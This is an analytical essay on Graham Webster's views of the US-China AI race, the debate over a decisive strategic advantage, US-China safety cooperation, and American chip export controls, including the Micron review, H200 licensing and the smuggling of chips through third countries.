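Webster is right that training a model in California does not make it democratic. But the more careful supporters of the race view compare governments, and need not claim anything about the character of the software. In a May 2026 policy document, Anthropic argued that democracies must stay ahead of governments like China's because AI would soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale. Webster's reply doesn't address that argument. In the same interview, he said that American courts ought to find the administration's speech rules illegal, and "we'll see how the courts do". Chinese citizens cannot expect a court to overrule the Party on censorship. This difference between the countries could shrink, but Anthropic's argument depends on it.

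### The case for a race

The Trump administration published its 28-page AI Action Plan in July 2025 with "Winning the Race" on the cover. The plan called for reducing regulation, building data centres faster, supplying American AI to allies and keeping adversaries' technology out of the United States. Webster saw it as a plan to capture the economic value of AI and any security advantage. He noticed some overlap with China's governance plan, since both encouraged open models and the use of AI to upgrade industry. He thought it contained too little about preventing harm, although it recommended screening synthetic DNA orders and testing whether advanced models threatened national security.

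The idea has support well beyond one administration. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission told Congress that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor". Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's leading Democrat, compared DeepSeek's January 2025 breakthrough to Sputnik to call for more effort.

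The most demanding version of the race argument rests on what strategists call a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that rivals can neither resist the leader nor catch up. AI that does AI research would speed up its own improvement, so a lead of a few months could grow into one of years. The leader could then build weapons and cyber tools faster than its rival could counter them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would depend on who got there first. If he is right, the marginal leads Webster asks about matter because they compound.

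Someone can want the free world to get AI first without supporting deregulation. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that getting it first matters more as AI becomes more important. But after examining what safety rules would cost, he finds their effect on the race so small that "even the sign is uncertain".

Critics often point out who benefits from the story of a US-China AI race. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the reporter Yi-Ling Liu describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI stood to gain military contracts. Such commercial interests help explain why the story spread so easily in Washington, but they don't make it false.

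The better reply is that rivals may follow too quickly for any lead to become decisive. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, expects Chinese laboratories to be close behind if American ones reach superintelligence. He notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. Wang allows an exception for an advantage so decisive that it takes effect at once, which is what people like Aschenbrenner fear.

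### Kahl's middle position

Colin Kahl, a Stanford political scientist who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, took a position between the two camps in January 2026. His Foreign Affairs essay, *The Myth of the AI Race*, criticises the Action Plan for treating AI as "a contest with a single finish line and a single victor". Kahl argues that the United States and China are on different paths to AI leadership, and has called the result "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the two superpowers have different strengths.

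Like Webster, Kahl rejects the idea that the race has a finish line, but Kahl still treats the two countries as the main competitors. Webster would rather break the subject down into particular technologies, companies and uses before asking what they mean for a nation. Events could more easily prove Kahl wrong, since Webster mostly asks other people for definitions, which events can't refute. The subtitle of Kahl's essay states that neither country can achieve true dominance, and a decisive American or Chinese breakthrough would disprove that.

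CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* gives economic support to Kahl's picture. It explains how China could gain a lot of productivity by building AI into its leading industries, even while its best models and chips lag. Those gains could then fund better models. But if the decisive-advantage theory is right, the economic gains would do little to reassure a defence ministry.

### The autumn of 2026

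Later results count against Webster's doubts about an AI Einstein, at least in mathematics. OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture, which had been open for years, concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it herself, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Aaronson also reported OpenAI's proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. Fourteen months after Webster spoke, AI was doing mathematics at the level he had doubted. Schmidt had allowed five to ten years, though he was predicting a tool on every phone.

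"Text extrusion machines" was therefore a poor description of where the technology was going. The objection about phones never mattered much, because a phone only has to connect to a data centre. The results also weaken his claim that AGI is too speculative to plan around. The decisive-advantage theory depends on AI that can do original research, and the proofs Aaronson described are original research in mathematics. The "big bet" is more likely to succeed than it was in 2025, although proving theorems is not the same as designing better AI, let alone better weapons.

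A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture does not weaken the other parts of Webster's argument. There is still no agreed definition of AGI, so a race to build it has no defined finish line. The proof does not make China worse at building robots or make an American model democratic. It also does not show whether a more capable system would obey its makers, and if anything, that question becomes more pressing as AI gets stronger.

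### Catastrophic risk and cooperation

Webster separates Bostrom's scenario, in which a superintelligence breaks out and kills everyone, from other talk of AI catastrophe. He told Hendrix that the scenario was "fun sci-fi stuff" that nobody needed to take very seriously, partly because such events are hard to predict. That is a weak reason, since an event can be both unpredictable and likely. His dismissal is also in tension with his own warning that a superintelligence might escape its developers' control. Elsewhere in the interview he called himself agnostic about existential risk, which is probably the fairer statement of his view.

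The other part is the concrete risk that AI could help a moderately skilled person design and order dangerous DNA, or make it much easier to break into computer systems. Webster thinks the American and Chinese governments share an interest in preventing both, because the attackers might be states, criminals or "groups of nerds in basements". He noted that Schmidt, whom he otherwise criticizes, had reportedly gone to China in 2025 to argue that some of these dangers require cooperation between the two countries.

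They may still disagree about how to get there. According to an essay in Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if American AI is comfortably ahead, so even people who want cooperation should want the United States to keep its lead. But several people in Shanghai told Webster they expected the more advanced American models to run into the dangers first, like a canary in a coal mine. A country that expects this may be content to wait and watch.

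Events in 2026 fit parts of both accounts. After a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would work out how to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". The United States was ahead at the time, which is a condition of the Noahpinion argument. But US policy had also changed. ChinaFile's editors thought Mythos had "spooked" officials in an administration that had come to office opposing limits on AI companies. In August 2025 Webster had worried that no international effort could contain the risks if the United States did not restrain its own companies. By June 2026 an executive order had introduced a first, weak restraint, a voluntary 30-day government review of new models before release.

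The one previous round of AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little, and China sent diplomats to it instead of technical experts. But later that year the two presidents agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. A contributor to ChinaFile suggested screening orders for synthetic DNA as a realistic next step. In November 2026 Liu and Widder wrote that Trump and Xi were expected to continue the discussion at a summit in Shenzhen. Webster had already raised a harder question for them in 2025, about when a model becomes too dangerous to release openly. He thought neither government had an answer, and both wanted their companies' open models to be used as widely as possible.

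## Chip export controls and technology restrictions

Webster has said much less about chip export controls than about the AI race. DigiChina's newsletter archive from January 2023 to May 2025 lists only one piece on chips, about a Chinese measure against an American company. His other substantial comments date from August 2025: an article on why the Biden administration restricted chip sales, and a few sentences to Hendrix about what the restrictions might do to Chinese investment. He has given no widely reported verdict on the October 2022 rules or on the later decisions to loosen and tighten them, though his own newsletter may contain one. His doubts about the race don't reveal his view of the controls, since someone can think that "winning AI" means nothing and still want to keep the best chips away from the Chinese military.

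In 2018 Webster wanted every national security measure to have a credible connection to national security, and two years later he judged the first Trump administration's moves against TikTok and WeChat by the same standard. Webster (2020) argued in *App bans won't make US security risks disappear* that politics and a wish to look tough on China explained those moves better than any real privacy or security concern. He added that regulating digital platforms was still a hard problem. Chip controls are easier to defend by his standard than the app bans were, because militaries can use the chips directly.

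### The Micron review

On 31 March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a security review of everything that Micron, an American memory chip maker, sold in the country. The one-paragraph notice contained little more than the names of the laws behind the review. In DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China’s Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023), Webster translated the notice and tried to work out what had prompted the review.

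The review system was supposed to assess each purchase separately. An operator of critical information infrastructure, a loosely defined category that Webster had described to Congress's commission, must file for review before buying network products that might affect national security. Each approval covers one product in one use, so hardware that officials clear for a slightly sensitive factory needs separate approval for use in the electric grid.

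A review of a whole company did not fit that procedure. Webster wrote that one operator might have filed to buy Micron products, but then the rules would have had the regulator deal with that operator. Or the review office might have received many filings and decided to examine the supplier all at once. He thought the most likely explanation might be that the office was improvising, as it had with the ride-hailing company DiDi in 2021. It opened a review of DiDi two days after the company listed in New York. Regulators wrote a rule only afterwards requiring such a review for foreign listings by companies with data on more than a million users. DiDi eventually paid a fine of 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion.

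Webster cited Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, who pointed out that China's review measures count the risk of supplies stopping for "political, diplomatic, and trade factors". After the American export controls of October 2022, any American chipmaker carried that risk, however good its products were. Chinese media also accused Micron of lobbying for the American restrictions. Webster reported this claim but said he had not checked it.

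He ended by asking whether the system would go on distinguishing between products and uses or become a way to ban suppliers. Six weeks later, on 21 May, the regulator said it had found "relatively serious" risks in Micron's products and warned infrastructure operators against buying them, Fortune (2023) reported. For those operators, this was close to a ban on the company. The case shows a drawback of export controls. They make American supply less dependable, which gives Chinese regulators a legal reason to drop American suppliers. It doesn't show that the controls caused the review, since officials who wanted to punish Micron could have found other grounds.

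### The bet behind the controls

In an August 2025 WIRED article that drew on interviews with former Biden administration officials, Webster called the chip export controls "a high-stakes bet" that the United States could hold China back, and that this would be worth the lost exports and the damage to relations. When the Commerce Department announced the controls in 2022, it stressed weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. Several former officials told Webster that key people in the administration also backed the controls because they believed AI was nearing an inflection point, perhaps a system that could improve itself, and would not risk China getting there first. The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes the article in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*.

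This is the kind of specific purpose Webster keeps asking for, although he had to get it from interviews nearly three years later. Calling the policy a bet leaves open whether it was a bad one. Farrell drew his own conclusion that it was, writing that the plan to control AI's development through chips was "in tatters". That now looks premature. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, the same belief about self-improving AI is at the centre of the current argument over them.

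The Trump administration was already loosening the rules when Webster's article came out. In July 2025 it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called this "a strategic misstep", according to Phenomenal World (2025). In December Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, and a January rule set up case-by-case licensing. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts".

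The Commerce Department tightened policy again on 16 November 2026, when it restricted remote access to advanced chips (Tang, 2026, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*). Chinese developers had been renting computing power in data centres abroad that ran on chips they could not legally buy. The new rule is compatible with the H200 sales because it covers only chips that China is barred from buying, but it's hard to say what the two policies together are meant to achieve. A government trying to deny China compute would not license a million H200s, and one trying to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology would have less reason to stop them renting. Webster's question about purpose is worth putting to the administration, whatever he thinks of either policy.

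### Where China's capital goes

Webster told Hendrix that American semiconductor policy was "designed to hold back China's progress", and that people he met in Shanghai treated this as a fact of life. He suggested the policy might have an unintended benefit for China. American companies were all spending heavily on the largest data centres ever built. Chinese companies could not buy the most expensive chips or compete at that scale, so they were "capitalizing a bunch of other stuff". If sheer compute doesn't bring "the ultimate victory", he said, the Chinese investments may prove more productive on average.

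This argument needs more than the one condition he stated. Chinese companies have to be really short of chips, not smuggling them in or renting them abroad. The money they save also has to go into something useful. Webster heard a lot in Shanghai about manufacturing and power systems, which could pay off well, but some of the money is going into copying a supply chain that already exists elsewhere. In congressional testimony quoted by the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group, Kyle Chan listed the parts of that chain: photoresist, etching tools, design software, memory, packaging, and even advanced lithography machines. China might need all of these for its security, but without the controls it could have bought many of them more cheaply.

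For the argument to hold, American data centres must also earn less than the Chinese alternatives. They might if companies have overbuilt, but a data centre that fails to produce a superintelligence can still serve paying customers. Average return is also the wrong measure for anyone worried about a decisive breakthrough.

An American official could accept Webster's whole argument, expect China to end up with the better factories, and still support controls as insurance against a breakthrough there. Brookings published a related argument for the H200 sales, that strict controls make little sense unless superintelligence is imminent. But it relied on the claim that AI progress had plateaued, which the mathematical results of autumn 2026 have made outdated.

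### McGuire's case for controls

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations believes compute decides who leads in AI. In November 2025 testimony, he argued that chipmaking tools are the United States' strongest leverage. Finished chips wear out and go out of date, and a country cut off from them can recover if it learns to make its own, but it cannot make enough good ones without the tools.

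CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a strategy that combines export controls with a rapid build-up of computing power in the United States and its partners. It says GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips and cites forecasts that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. If the forecasts are right, China could increase its chip supply every year and still fall further behind.

Such a policy depends on knowing who the buyers are. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American chips to Chinese customers. In October 2023 the Commerce Department blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later Megaspeed passed to a new Singaporean owner, and within four days Nvidia had certified it as a cloud provider.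 Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was nominally Singaporean.

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that he did not know at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. McGuire complained that Huang would not say how many chips the company had received. The November rules require a licence for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. McGuire also expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China any of its deep ultraviolet immersion machines, used to print circuits onto chips. The act would be the closest Washington has come to the policy he recommended in 2025.

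### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The usual reply to McGuire is that controls lead China to learn to do without American technology. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that denying China American chips would push it to build better chips of its own and eventually weaken American leadership. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reported a study that found the controls had already had a similar effect.

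But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, China's leaders identified advanced semiconductors as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago, and would like to keep buying American chips while they build up their own production. Webster's 2018 testimony partly supports both sides. He thought nothing could stop China's drive for self-reliance, but also that the ZTE cutoff had strengthened it.

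Export controls can slow China down even if they make it try harder, because effort can't make up for the machines it lacks. Chan told Congress that the controls "have bought us some time". Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, likewise concludes that they can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. He wants Washington to combine narrower restrictions with investment at home.

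Rhodium Group estimated the 2030 ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms.

| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese firms rent compute through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter: strict enforcement and no H200 licences | 17 times | 5 times |

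Even if the critics are completely right that tight controls make Chinese chipmaking succeed and loose ones would have left it weak, the United States would have a fivefold lead in compute in 2030 under either policy, on these estimates. The critics could still argue that under tight controls the United States would have lost years of sales, and that a China with its own chip industry would be in a much better position after 2030.

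### The evidence of 2026

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch noted that China has plenty of energy but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. McGuire can cite this as a sign that the chip shortage is real, and so can Webster, whose argument begins with China being unable to compete at that scale. But Epoch's comparison covers only two sites, and Rhodium's figure for all the computing capacity Chinese firms can use shows a smaller gap, with an American lead of six or seven times in 2027 before any further tightening of export controls.

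Huawei's chips are still good enough for some serious work. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that they were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. Answering users' questions is easier than training a frontier model because the work divides into many small requests, while training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. An earlier analysis in Just Security described DeepSeek as dependent on American chips for training while it adapted its models to run on Chinese ones. McGuire's case would be much weaker if a Chinese company trained a leading model entirely on Huawei chips at a cost close to an American rival's.

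Estimates conflict on how far Chinese models trail American ones, partly because public rankings leave out American companies' unreleased models. Webster told Hendrix in 2025 that the best Chinese models were "a bit behind" on the measures popular at the time, and he objected to the assumption that all AI develops along one path. If the gap in models is small while the gap in compute is large, that would seem to support him, since it suggests that the extra chips improve the models only a little.

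Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may also explain why the gap has narrowed. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason for the narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

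If the official is right, Chinese companies have been getting some of the benefit of American compute without owning the chips. The small gap would then be weak evidence against McGuire's view that compute matters, but chip controls would not be enough to protect an American lead. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) had already warned that controls on chips and hardware alone would not stop China developing advanced AI. If distillation turns out to have contributed little, Chinese laboratories have found ways to achieve more with less compute, which would support Webster's argument more.

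Smuggled and rented chips also make the evidence hard to interpret, because nobody has published a reliable count of them. A strong Chinese model might result from clever engineering or from Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The November rules could make the next few years easier to interpret if officials enforce them. Chinese models that kept pace without rented chips or American outputs to copy would be strong evidence against the view that compute decides leadership. If they fell steadily behind, McGuire would have the stronger argument about AI models, though Webster could still be right about which country had invested its money more productively.
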